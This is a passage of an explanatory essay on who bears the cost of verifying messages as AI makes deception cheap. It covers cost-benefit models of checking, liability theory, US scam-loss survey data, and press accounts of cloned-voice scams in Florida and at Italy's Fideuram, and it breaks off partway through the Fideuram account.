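# Who Can Afford Verification When Generative AI Makes Deception Cheap

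## What it costs to check whether something is real

Verification means finding out whether a message, person, recording or document is what it appears to be. People do it all day, mostly without noticing, when they recognise a sister's voice on the phone, glance at the letterhead on a bill, or spot three spelling mistakes in an email from "the bank". These habits worked because good imitations used to be hard to make. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has removed most of that difficulty. Scientific American, introducing an interview with the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid, wrote that imitation that once took time, skill and special tools now comes on demand. A deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered sound, image or video that passes for a real person or event, takes very little money or effort to make. The recipient still has to check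 it, and checking has not become easier at anything like the same rate.

The verification cost is everything a check uses up, and money is often the smallest part of it.

- **Time.** A text from a phone company demands payment today, and the customer stops work to puzzle over whether it is real.
- **Travel.** A tenant crosses town to see that an advertised flat exists before sending the deposit.
- **Tools.** A buyer who doubts a seller's photograph needs a decent phone and a data plan to search for earlier copies of the picture.
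- **Expertise.** Someone who gets a letter about an unclaimed inheritance pays a solicitor to read it.
- **Institutional access.** A company's finance director rings a named manager at the bank. An ordinary account holder joins the call-centre queue.

Delay comes on top. While the tenant was on the bus, somebody else may have taken the flat.

Most of these checks guard against scams, which the US Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1* defines as "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain". In practice, the scammer tricks someone into handing over either money or access to an account, and which of these it is strongly affects who bears the loss. The Federal Reserve's *ScamClassifier Model*, a set of questions that helps banks sort incidents, separates the two cases at its second step. In an authorised payment, the victim is deceived into making the transfer personally,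 as when a man sends $2,000 to a "landlord" who does not exist. In an unauthorised payment, a thief makes the transfer, perhaps with a password the man typed into a fake website. Bank guarantees have traditionally covered unauthorised payments, but it is much harder to get money back after an authorised one.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose a message asks for L dollars and has a probability p of being fake. Someone who always pays without checking loses p × L on average. A check costs c and catches a share d of the fakes, so it cuts the average loss to p × (1 − d) × L. The saving is the difference between the two, and the check is worth making when the saving exceeds its cost:

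p × d × L > c

Take a message with a 1 in 200 chance of being fake, a check that catches 80% of fakes, and a possible loss of $500, which is the median loss that Gallup (2026) found among US scam victims. The check is worth 1/200 × 0.8 × $500 = $2. At $15 an hour, that buys eight minutes. Now let the scammer use AI, so that the same check catches only 20% of fakes. Its value drops to 50 cents, or two minutes. (The values of p and d are illustrations, not measurements.)

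Dividing c by p × d gives the smallest loss that justifies a check, which makes checks easier to compare. In every row below, p is 1/200 and time is valued at $15 an hour.

| Check | Cost (c) | Share of fakes caught (d) | Smallest loss worth checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two minutes of looking, listening or reading for errors, ordinary fake | $0.50 | 0.8 | $125 |
| The same two minutes, AI-made fake | $0.50 | 0.2 | $500 |
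| Ten-minute call back to a number the person already had | $2.50 | 0.95 | $526 |
| Trip to a bank branch that costs an eight-hour shift | $120 | 0.95 | $25,263 |

AI's main effect on verification is to make quick checks much less useful while leaving slower ones roughly as good as they were. A look or a listen examines the message itself, which the software has learned to imitate, whereas a call back to a known number bypasses the message. A quick look used to be worth the effort for a $300 request. Against a good AI-made fake it no longer is, and a phone call takes too much effort for that amount, so the sensible response is either to take the risk or to ignore the message, real or not.

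Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, lists the everyday assumptions that fail in this way. People treat a familiar voice or face as proof of identity. They treat paperwork as evidence because it used to be hard to forge. They assume that a human reviewer has enough attention to check everything important. Ferrara's examples include fake receipts realistic enough to fool a clerk who glances at an expense claim.

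AI probably raises p as well as lowering d, because fakes are cheaper to make, and the model leaves this out. If p rose fourfold, to 1 in 50, the weak check would be worth $2 again and the phone call would be worth making for any loss above about $132. So a person facing more and better fakes should check more often and use more expensive checks. The model also leaves out real messages that a check wrongly rejects. If a check rejects one real message in a hundred, and each mistake costs $50 (a missed delivery, a lost job lead), false alarms cost about 50 cents per message. At the original p, that cancels the whole value of the check that catches 20% of fakes.

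### Why dollar sums hide who pays

A $500 loss may mean missed rent for a household with $1,000, while one with $10,000 can absorb it with some discomfort. The analysis so far has ignored this difference. Economists often model it with logarithmic utility, which assumes that each doubling of a person's money adds the same amount of wellbeing. Under that assumption, the loss hurts the poorer household about thirteen and a half times as much.

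The cost side has the same problem, and the result can be perverse. Valued at the going wage, a ten-minute call costs $2.50 for a cleaner earning $15 an hour and $15 for a consultant earning $90 an hour. A planner adding up dollars would conclude that the cleaner should do the checking, because the cleaner's time is cheaper. The consultant can reasonably ignore any risk below about $3,150 and absorb the occasional loss, but the cleaner cannot absorb the loss and so has to spend the time checking.

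When checking requires travel, the order reverses. A salaried employee who can visit the branch at lunch pays only a $5 bus fare, so the trip is worthwhile for any loss above about $1,050. A shift worker without paid leave may lose the day's wages, which makes the same trip worthwhile only for losses above $25,000, a sum few shift workers have. Ferrara predicts that as the burden of proof grows, people without lawyers, specialised software or verified identities are likely to suffer disproportionately, and lists measuring unequal verification burdens among the research still to do.

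### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

It is reasonable to skip checks that cost more than they save. Herley (2009) made this argument about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, long before convincing AI fakes. His condition is similar to the one above. Advice that lowers the chance of a harm H by Δp is worth following only if following it costs less than Δp × H.

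The best-known example concerns phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords. Experts told people to read web addresses carefully. Herley estimated direct US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the country's 180 million online adults. Someone earning the minimum wage at the time made that much in under three minutes. If all those adults spent one minute a day reading addresses, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, that time would cost $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the losses.

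Herley then compared the advice with phishing in time alone. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and Herley assumed that each victim spent ten hours recovering, which averages to 2.22 minutes a year across all users. Following the advice for a minute a day would have taken each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long.

Refunds strengthened Herley's case. US rules capped a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days, and large banks promised to cover the full loss. Customers who could expect their money back had almost nothing to gain from vigilance. Herley cautioned that much of the advice does bring some benefit, that data on actual harm were scarce, and that nobody should read the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies.

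Gallup estimates that US scam losses in 2025 were about $68 billion. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) equates 87.5 million people with 33% of American adults, which implies about 265 million adults. The average loss is therefore roughly $260 per adult, equal to about 17 hours of work a year at $15 an hour. That puts the break-even point at just under three minutes a day, compared with under three minutes a year in Herley's calculation.

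Herley counted only phishing, while Gallup's total covers every kind of scam that victims reported in a survey, most of which may have involved no AI. Still, the gap between the two figures is large enough to change whether some advice is worth following. A check that stopped every loss would justify at most three minutes a day. One that caught 80% would justify about two and a quarter minutes, and one that caught 20%, the rate in the worked example with AI-made fakes, would justify 34 seconds. A minute a day of careful looking and listening is therefore worthwhile at the 80% rate but not at the 20% rate, and the justified time has to cover every dubious call, text and email that day. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that 92% of US adults meet a suspected scam attempt at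 least once a month.

Herley's calculation and the new one are also both flawed because they use today's losses to measure what checking is worth. Scammers took $68 billion from a population that already hangs up on strangers and deletes odd emails, so that figure is the most that *additional* checking could save. If everyone stopped being careful, losses would rise, and scammers would presumably send more messages too.

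Herley's argument about refunds has aged worst. The guarantees Herley quoted cover money that someone else removes from an account, and they don't obviously protect a person who made the transfer personally after a convincing phone call. The recommendation to concentrate effort where the harm is, instead of spreading it evenly, has held up best. Twenty minutes spent confirming a $5,000 transfer costs $5 and, at p = 1/200 and d = 0.95, saves nearly $24 on average. The same twenty minutes spent on a $50 parking fine saves 24 cents.

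### Who should do the checking

The "externalities" of Herley's title are costs that fall on someone other than the party causing them. Spam is the clearest example. One documented campaign sent 350 million messages and produced $2,731 of sales. Herley calculated that if 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds of attention, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth $28,188, or about ten times the campaign's sales. The sender had no reason to consider that loss. Security advice can have the same effect even when nobody acts in bad faith. A bank that publishes a page of warnings pays to write it, but its customers spend their own time reading and following it.

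One remedy is to move the loss to whoever can prevent it, but this can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A customer who is sure of a refund may send the money without making the ten-minute call. Britain's rule that banks repay scam victims offers some evidence on how much this matters. Moral hazard also affects banks. A bank that never bears scam losses has L = 0 in its own version of the inequality, so no check that costs it anything is worth making, however many customers it would protect. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, a set of chapters from a book then due out in 2003, separates two functions of liability rules: they change how much care people take, and they decide who carries the remaining risk. A full refund can insure a poor household well and still give people too little reason to take care, or the reverse.

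One theory of how to choose comes from tort law, the law on compensation for harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on the party able to prevent the harm at the least cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998), Judge Learned Hand's earlier opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* was the first to use an explicit cost-benefit test to assign liability. Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of the accident times the loss, which is the inequality above with a perfect check (d = 1). Calabresi's approach compares c across everyone who could have acted, so who could have prevented the harm at the least cost matters more than whether the victim was careless.

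Suppose a fake text from "the bank" reaches a million phones. If every recipient spends two minutes checking it, that takes $500,000 worth of their time at $15 an hour, and they will have to do it again with the next text. If a phone company can recognise and block the sender, it pays for the check once. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes the same problem in scientific publishing. The labour of writing a plausible paper used to filter out many bad ones, but AI has weakened that filter, and each reader who wants to verify a paper has to check it from scratch. The setting and stakes differ, but in both cases the checking is repeated, which is the strongest reason to look for someone who can do it before the text or paper reaches the recipient.

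The million recipients are strangers who cannot, in practice, agree to pool their money and pay the phone company to filter their messages. Whether the company filters them therefore depends on what the law or its own interests require.

The cheapest avoider can be hard to identify when a single scam passes through a social network, a phone company and two banks, each of which could have interrupted it. Some facts are available only to the victim, such as that a customer's daughter never calls on Tuesdays. "Cheapest" also refers to total cost, regardless of who bears it. A careless reading could therefore justify making shift workers responsible for their own checks because their time is cheap. For Calabresi's test to work, the inequality above must count a lost day's wages according to what the loss means to the worker.

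### Scarce verification, and whether its cost is heading to infinity

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which companies hand work to AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Each task has two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result is roughly an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the truth to come out, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer finds out within seconds that code does not compile, while an investor may wait years to learn that a strategy was bad. Because people gain experience slowly, the cost to automate falls faster than the cost to verify, which leaves a growing range of tasks that machines can do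 cheaply but nobody can afford to check.

Companies then deploy the unchecked work anyway, and Catalini and colleagues explain why the market does not stop them. A firm that verifies its AI's output pays the whole cost, but others share the benefit through common tools and precedents, and others also bear some of the harm when the firm does not verify. If the firm bears a share ϑ (theta) of that harm, it adds verification until the cost of one more unit equals ϑ times the harm that the unit prevents. The best outcome for society would require ϑ to be 1. If another dollar of checking would prevent $3 of harm and the firm bears a quarter of it, the dollar saves the firm only 75 cents, so the firm does not spend it. As ϑ approaches zero, so does the checking, which is moral hazard again. Buyers who cannot tell checked work from unchecked work will not pay extra for checking, so careful firms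 lose out. Catalini and colleagues propose strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit trails, all of which raise ϑ, along with public money for shared verification tools.

The widening gap is a theoretical result. It follows from the assumption that human checking cannot grow as fast as computing power, which the paper does not test by measuring verification costs. The model also needs adapting before it can be applied to scam victims. In the model, the company that uses the AI decides how much to verify, and a court can make that company pay. In a scam, the person using the AI is a criminal who has usually vanished, and the target has to do the verifying. Liability can reach only the parties in between, which are the bank that moved the money, the platform that carried the advertisement, and perhaps the developer whose software cloned the voice. Choosing which of them to hold liable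 therefore matters more than it does in the original model.

Ferrara goes further than Catalini and colleagues, writing in the published version of *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) that cheap forgery "forces the societal cost of verifying that evidence toward infinity". This is literally right for checks whose d shrinks toward zero as fakes improve. The smallest loss worth checking is c divided by p × d, so it grows without limit as d shrinks. A two-minute look that was once worthwhile for a loss of $125 is worthwhile only for losses of at least $10,000 when it catches one fake in a hundred.

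But calling back on a known number still pays for itself from $526, however good the fake is. It doesn't depend on finding a flaw in the voice, only on the scammer being unable to intercept the call. Ferrara recommends that institutions rely on authenticated procedures, such as a second approval by another channel before a large transfer, instead of trusting things that look authentic. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect signed records of where a file came from to lower the cost of checking. The cost of verification therefore rises only until it reaches the price of the cheapest check that doesn't rely on appearances.

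The price of checking varies greatly from one person to another. It is $2.50 for someone with the bank's number saved and ten free minutes, and $120 for a shift worker who can settle the matter only at a branch. Sometimes no check is available. When a recording of a private conversation surfaces and the only other person who was in the room denies it, no outside procedure can settle what was said, and the listener can only judge the sound. The phrase in Ferrara's preprint of the same paper, that verification "becomes a privilege", describes the general case better than "infinity", which overstates it.

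## Who loses money to scams and who gets it back

Checking is a much greater burden for some people than for others, so scam losses should also be uneven. American data mostly support this, but the pattern takes some work to see because the two main kinds of source give conflicting results. Government agencies count complaints from victims, while researchers survey a sample of the public, including people who never complained to anyone. Nearly all the figures cover scams of every kind, whether or not they involved AI.

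### What the complaint totals contain

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is a website where anyone can report an online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints for the year and $20.877 billion in losses, which were 26% higher than in 2024. Some of those losses have little to do with tricking private individuals. Business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates an email account to redirect a payment, cost $3.0 billion and often hits companies. The total also includes almost $1.6 billion lost by complainants outside the United States. What the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud makes up 45% of the complaints and 85% of the losses. The rest of the complaints include data breaches, ransomware and phishing messages.

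The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, keeps its own fraud database. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, gives totals of 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. The FBI's complaint centre is one of nearly 180 organisations that feed the database, so the two agencies' totals overlap and can't be added together.

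Victims are more likely to report larger losses to both agencies. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), only 13% of scams reached either the FTC or federal law enforcement. The share was 3% for losses under $125, 11% for losses between $125 and $1,999, and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more. This largely explains why the average FBI complaint involves $20,699 while the median scam in the survey cost $500.

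Even 13% may be too high. Gallup estimates that 15.1 million adults lost money to a scam in 2025, so a 13% reporting rate would mean that about 2 million victims reported to federal agencies. In 2024, according to FTC data that the Aspen Institute cites, only 38% of fraud reports mentioned a loss. If that share held in 2025, about 1.1 million of the FTC's 3 million reports came from people who had lost money. The FTC also cites earlier research that found only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. Some of Gallup's respondents may have remembered reporting a scam when they had only intended to.

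### What the surveys asked

Three recent surveys avoid the reporting problem, but each measured something different.

| Survey | Sample | What counted | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | 5,173 adults, January–February 2026 | Deception that cost someone money in 2025, leaving out identity theft and card theft | 6% personally lost money |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 9,397 adults, April 2025 | Six kinds of online scam or attack, at any time in the past | 73% had experienced at least one, 21% had lost money |
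| Aspen Institute | 3,812 adults, December 2024–January 2025 | Any taking or attempted taking of money in the past year, by deception or without permission | 33% had experienced it |

The second of these comes from *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025), published by the non-partisan Pew Research Center. All three used panels weighted to resemble the adult population.

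The gap between 6% and 33% comes mostly from different definitions. The Aspen Institute also counted people whom someone had tried but failed to rob. It estimated unrefunded losses of at least $42.7 billion, at an average of nearly $2,400. If that average is per person with an unrefunded loss, about 18 million adults, or 7% of adults, lost money for good. That is close to Gallup's 15 million, even though the Aspen figure includes thefts that involved no deception.

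Estimates of the total loss are much less certain. Gallup reached its $68 billion by multiplying the adult population (267 million) by the share who had lost money (5.8%) and by their average loss ($4,371). That average comes from a few hundred people, and a few very large losses pull it up. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. With that range, the calculation in the previous section gives from 1.4 to 4.7 minutes a day as the time worth spending on perfect checks.

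Surveys of this size can barely measure the largest losses. The FBI received complaints from 12,444 people aged 60 or over who had lost more than $100,000. Even if the true number were ten times as high, a random sample of 5,173 adults would include only two or three such victims. Surveys also miss victims who don't know they are being scammed. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% had not realised it was a scam.

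Other estimates scale up from complaints. The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about sixteen times what they reported. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated $148.2 billion for 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). For older adults alone, the FTC's 2024 estimate ranges from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The range is that wide mostly because the FTC has to guess how much fraud goes unreported. The GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended a government-wide estimate and a definition of scams, but the FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

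Companies helped pay for two of the surveys, and some of them would pay more if the law moved scam losses from victims to banks or platforms. Gallup's funders include JPMorganChase, the American Bankers Association Foundation, AT&T, Match Group and Meta. The Aspen Institute's include JPMorganChase, Amazon, Block, Target and the payment service Zelle. Both organizations state that the findings are their own, and several findings, such as how rarely victims get their money back, do not make the funders look good. Any influence is more likely to be in the choice of questions. Gallup reports that 82% of adults think the government does too little to prevent scams, but gives no matching figure for banks, phone companies or platforms. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, whose main funder is a charitable trust, 68% said the government was doing a bad job of reducing online scams, and 56%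 said the same of technology companies.

### Income

The three surveys appear to contradict each other on income. In the Pew survey, people at all income levels were about equally likely to have experienced an online scam or attack, but poorer people were more likely to have lost money. Gallup found more victims among poorer adults. The Aspen Institute reported the same risk for the lowest income group (below $25,000) and the highest (above $100,000).

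For the Pew result, Gottfried and colleagues adjusted family incomes for household size and local prices. They defined lower income as under about $49,400 for a household of three and upper income as over about $148,200.

| Has this ever happened to you? (% of adults) | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackers stole card details and used them | 43 | 50 | 54 |
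| Bought something online that was fake or never came, with no refund | 40 | 36 | 33 |
| Gave away personal information after a scam message | 29 | 21 | 19 |
| Put money into a fake online investment | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| At least one of six kinds of scam or attack | 72 | 75 | 75 |
| Three or more kinds | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| Lost money to an online scam or attack | 26 | 20 | 15 |

Exposure looks equal across incomes because card theft rises with income, while the three kinds of fraud in the table that depend on deceiving the victim all fall. Card theft presumably rises because richer people have more cards and use them more. This difference also affects losses, since banks refund card theft far more readily than payments victims made themselves.

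Gallup left out card theft, so it measured only the part of victimization that falls as income rises, which removes most of the conflict with Pew. It found that 7% of adults without a bachelor's degree lost money to a scam in 2025, compared with 4% of those with one (Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*). Lower-income households also reported more scams. Gallup notes that such differences are statistically significant but that demographics are generally a poor predictor of who becomes a victim.

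The Aspen Institute's claim of equal risk has a weaker basis. It found that people with incomes under $25,000 made up 26.7% of victims and people with incomes over $100,000 made up 26.9%. These shares of victims show equal risk only if the two income groups are the same size. For illustration, if 15% of adults were in the lower group and 40% in the upper one, then with a third of all adults affected, the risk would be 59% in the lower group and 22% in the upper one. The Aspen definition of a victim also makes the groups' risks look more similar, because it counts attempted scams, which better-off people report more often. In the Pew survey, 72% of upper-income adults received scam emails at least weekly, against 58% of lower-income adults, and the gap for text messages was about as wide.

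The Aspen Institute did find that people with incomes under $50,000 made up a larger share of those who had experienced several frauds or scams in a year (44.7%) than of those who had experienced one (37.7%). These figures also need some caution. People with incomes over $100,000 made up 30.1% of one-time victims and 27.7% of repeat victims but only 26.9% of all victims, when the combined figure should lie between the other two. Still, Pew found a difference in the same direction, with 27% of lower-income adults and 18% of upper-income adults having experienced three or more kinds of scam or attack.

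Poorer Americans probably lose money to deception more often, and the number of scam messages they receive doesn't explain it. Scammers may exploit needs that are more common among poorer people, such as a cheap flat or a job that starts at once. Poorer people may also find it harder to check what they are told. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also aren't adjusted for age, and young adults, who tend to earn less, were the most likely in the Pew survey to have lost money.

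Gallup's interviews with 20 victims or members of their households show that many people check and are still deceived. A woman in her twenties looked up a company's website, its LinkedIn page and its employees' profiles before applying for a freelance job that turned out to be a scam. A woman in her thirties made an appointment and visited a house she had found on a rental site. The visit showed that the house existed, but not that the person offering it had the right to rent it out. She paid $1,250 for the first month and then two more months' rent, which was all the money the family had.

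Other interviews show how important it is to have someone else to ask. One man's mother, who had already lost money to a fake text, now saves doubtful messages until he gets home from school. He worries that one day she won't wait. An accountant said that at her work, a colleague has to phone the recipient and confirm the details before a wire transfer goes out. She had no such check when she lost her own money to a fake advertisement on social media.

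### Race and age

Racial differences are larger than the income differences on some measures, and they recur in all three surveys.

| % of each group | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ever lost money to an online scam or attack (Gottfried and colleagues) | 18 | 29 | 25 | 22 |
| Ever gave away personal information after a scam message (Gottfried and colleagues) | 20 | 33 | 27 | 29 |
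| Ever put money into a fake online investment (Gottfried and colleagues) | 4 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Personally lost money to a scam in 2025 (Ash) | 5 | 8 | 9 | – |
| Felt blamed after reporting a loss (Aspen Institute) | 9.7 | 28.7 | 17.0 | 21.3 |

The Asian figures from Gottfried and colleagues cover only English speakers and have a margin of error of 5.5 points. None of the published comparisons holds income, age or education constant, so they cannot show how much of the gap is due to race itself. Black and White adults reported scam calls and emails at similar rates. The only clear difference in contact was on social media, where 43% of Black adults and 31% of White adults saw scam messages at least weekly.

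Gottfried and colleagues found that 26% of adults under 30 said they had lost money to an online scam, against 15% of those 65 and over, who have had many more years in which it could have happened. Americans expect the opposite, with 84% saying that people aged 65 and over are very or extremely likely to fall victim to an online scam and only 22% saying so of adults aged 30 and under. Gallup, which asked only about 2025, found no difference by age.

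Older people lose much more money each time. In the FBI's complaints, the average loss was about $5,000 for people in their twenties, $17,700 for people in their forties and $38,500 for people of 60 and over. The oldest group filed a quarter of the complaints that gave an age but suffered 46% of the losses. Much of this is because older people have more to lose. In a common kind of bank impersonation, the caller persuades the victim to move money in order to "protect" it, and the FTC (2026) notes that losses are often limited only by the funds available. A retired person also has few working years left to earn the money back.

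Reported scam losses among people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024 in the FTC's data, mainly because more people reported very large losses. In the FBI's data, they rose by 59% in 2025 alone, to $7.7 billion. Much of that increase came from fake investments, where this age group's losses rose from $1.8 billion in 2024 to $3.5 billion in 2025. Complaints from older people also rose by 37% that year, so some of the growth may come from better reporting.

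### What victims get back

Gallup found that victims reported 55% of scams to a bank, 25% to a payment app, and 18% to state or local police. Among victims who reported nothing, 75% said a report would not recover the money, and 58% were unsure where to send one. Victims recovered none of their money in 66% of scams, and the pattern was generally the same for payment apps and cards. Among victims who did report, 53% were dissatisfied with the outcome and 30% were satisfied.

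Among scammed households with incomes under $80,000, roughly the US median, 58% told Gallup that the scam had caused severe (28%) or moderate (30%) financial hardship, compared with 46% across all incomes. Even small losses caused hardship. A woman in her sixties who lost $100 to a fake job offer said the money would have covered a month's petrol or the phone bill, and that her household already relied on food pantries. The median scam loss was $500, and Gallup cites a Federal Reserve estimate that 31% of adults could cover an unexpected expense of at most $500 from savings.

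A refund doesn't undo all the harm. Among households that recovered all their money, 17% still described the hardship as severe and 21% as moderate. Delays in getting money back are hardest on people without savings. One woman who lives from one pay packet to the next got her money back after three days, but pointed out that a three-day wait can leave someone without petrol to get to work.

The fastest official way to get money back works mainly for large transfers. When a victim reports a recent bank transfer, the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze it. In 2025 the FBI did this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft. Of that, $679 million, or 58%, was frozen, though a freeze does not by itself return the money to the victim. The average case involved almost $300,000, and there were more than a million complaints in total. People aged 60 and over accounted for 642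 cases, about one for every 300 complaints from that age group.

A case from August 2025 shows how much institutional access matters in recovering stolen money. Buyers of a home wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their lawyers. They told their own bank, and their real lawyers contacted the receiving bank, without success. After the buyers filed a complaint, the FBI asked the receiving bank to freeze the account, and the bank confirmed that the full amount was still there.

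Refunds have become harder to win through the courts. The FTC used to recover money for consumers mostly under one section of its founding law, until the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section does not allow courts to award money. The agency now relies on narrower powers that apply to breaches of specific rules (FTC, 2025). It still obtained more than $1.8 billion for consumers in the 2025 fiscal year, but that sum covers unfair business practices in general. Recovering money requires a defendant with assets within reach, which criminals abroad seldom have.

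The FBI has had more success in stopping payments before they happen. Through its Operation Level Up programme, agents identify people who are paying into fake cryptocurrency investments and call to warn them. The FBI estimates that the 3,780 people it notified in 2025 saved about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each on average. One was about to cash out $750,000 from a retirement account. The estimate depends on a guess about how much the victims would otherwise have sent, but the FBI could see the pattern of fraud and did the checking for people who saw no reason to do it themselves.

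Lower-income people are also more likely to feel blamed when they report a loss. The Aspen Institute found that 14% of people who had reported a fraud or scam felt blamed or personally responsible because of the response. The figure was 23.2% for those with incomes under $50,000 and 7.1% for those with $100,000 or more. It was 23.7% for adults under 35 and 8.7% for the oldest group. Part of the income gap could reflect the type of loss, because the Aspen sample mixes deception with plain theft. Poorer people suffer relatively more deception and richer people more card theft, and an institution may be quicker to blame someone who sent the money personally than someone whose card number was stolen. Whatever the cause, feeling blamed gives people a reason not to report another loss.

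### How much of this involves AI

In 2025 the FBI classed 22,364 complaints as AI-related (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). Gallup's respondents said that 12% of scams included AI or a deepfake. Neither figure comes with trend data. The FBI's share of complaints is lower partly because its total includes data breaches and other crimes that are not scams. If every AI-related complaint were a fraud, they would make up 4.9% of fraud complaints, still below Gallup's 12%.

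The way each organisation asked probably accounts for more of the difference. A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the victim has to think to bring it up. Gallup asked directly whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, and direct questions usually get more yes answers. Its 12% represents fewer than 60 of the 472 households that described a scam, so the margin of error is about three points either way.

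Both figures could easily be too low, because victims often cannot tell when a scammer has used AI, for example to write polite, error-free messages. The FBI recorded $632 million in AI-related losses from investment scams, only 7% of the $8.6 billion that victims lost to investment scams overall. The FBI takes the gap as evidence that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also appear if most of these scams didn't use AI.

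The figures could also be too high. Scammers often use AI as bait, and the FTC has taken action against companies that falsely promised earnings from AI products. Someone who pays for a nonexistent "AI trading system" will naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if the scammer used nothing more advanced than a web page. Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses, so such cases could make up much of the total. Gallup's respondents were judging after the event and may have guessed that something so convincing must have been a deepfake.

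beSpacific reports that the Consumer Federation of America's estimate includes $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. That is almost exactly 7.1 times the FBI's figure of $893 million, and the federation's overall total is also 7.1 times the FBI's. The estimate therefore carries over any mistakes victims made about AI and enlarges them sevenfold.

In 2025, victims told the FBI they had lost just over $5 million to calls that used a relative's cloned voice to fake an emergency, the best-known use of AI in scams. That was about 0.6% of all reported AI-related losses. Families who believe they heard a real voice will not mention AI in their reports. As the clones improve, more victims will believe the voice was real, so the measured share could fall while the real share rises.

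## Cloned-voice calls to a family in Florida and a private bank in Italy

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, often from a short recording. According to press reports, voice clones were used in two recent deceptions. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, gave $15,000 in cash to a courier because she believed her daughter was in custody. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, ordered about €95 million to be sent abroad because he believed the group's chief executive had asked for it. A phone call of a few minutes would probably have exposed either deception.

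### The call to Dover

The AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell* entry dates the call to 9 July. In Fox 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, Brightwell recalls a hysterical, crying voice that she immediately took for her daughter's. The caller said she had crashed into a pregnant woman while texting and driving, and was using another phone because the authorities had confiscated hers. A man claiming to be a public defender then came on the line and asked for $15,000 in bail. According to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*, he warned Brightwell not to tell the bank what the cash was for because it would affect her daughter's credit. She withdrew the money, put it in a box and handed it to a driver who came to the house.

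The scammers soon called again, this time posing as a relative of the pregnant woman. The caller said the unborn baby had died and wanted $30,000 to keep the family from suing. Brightwell's grandson had been with her throughout and was panicking as much as she was. Then his mother happened to text him from her lunch break, which exposed the scam before Brightwell paid.

Under the earlier assumptions that a ten-minute call back costs $2.50 and catches 95% of fakes, it was worth Brightwell calling her daughter if the chance of a fake was above about 1 in 5,700. She put the chance lower than that. "I know my daughter's cry," she told a local station. A good clone leaves the call back just as effective, but lowers the target's estimate of that chance so far that checking seems pointless. Checking also seemed harmful, since as far as she knew, every minute of delay kept her daughter in a cell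 for another minute.

The claim that the daughter's phone had been confiscated explained the strange number and made calling her real one seem useless. The Independent, however, reports that the call appeared to come from the daughter's own number. If so, the scammers had faked the caller ID, and calling back would have rung the daughter's real phone.

The family bore the loss. A blog post by the security company Bitdefender, *Florida Woman Loses $15K to AI Voice Scam Mimicking Daughter in Distress*, quotes them describing the money as their savings, and they set up an online appeal to replace it. Brightwell withdrew the cash herself and handed it over in person, so there was no transfer for a bank to freeze.

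### The transfers from Fideuram

The newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the Fideuram story in September 2026. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) confirmed the outline with two unnamed people familiar with the matter, while Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The scam began when Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows Corriere's account, adds that the message gave technical problems as the reason Intesa could not make the payments itself.

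Molesini then took a call from someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, whom he knew personally and who headed the Italian office of the law firm A&O Shearman. The caller offered to act as intermediary. Emails that seemed to come from the firm then listed the companies and accounts to pay. Molesini told Fideuram's finance director to make the payments, and the money went mainly to China and Hong Kong.

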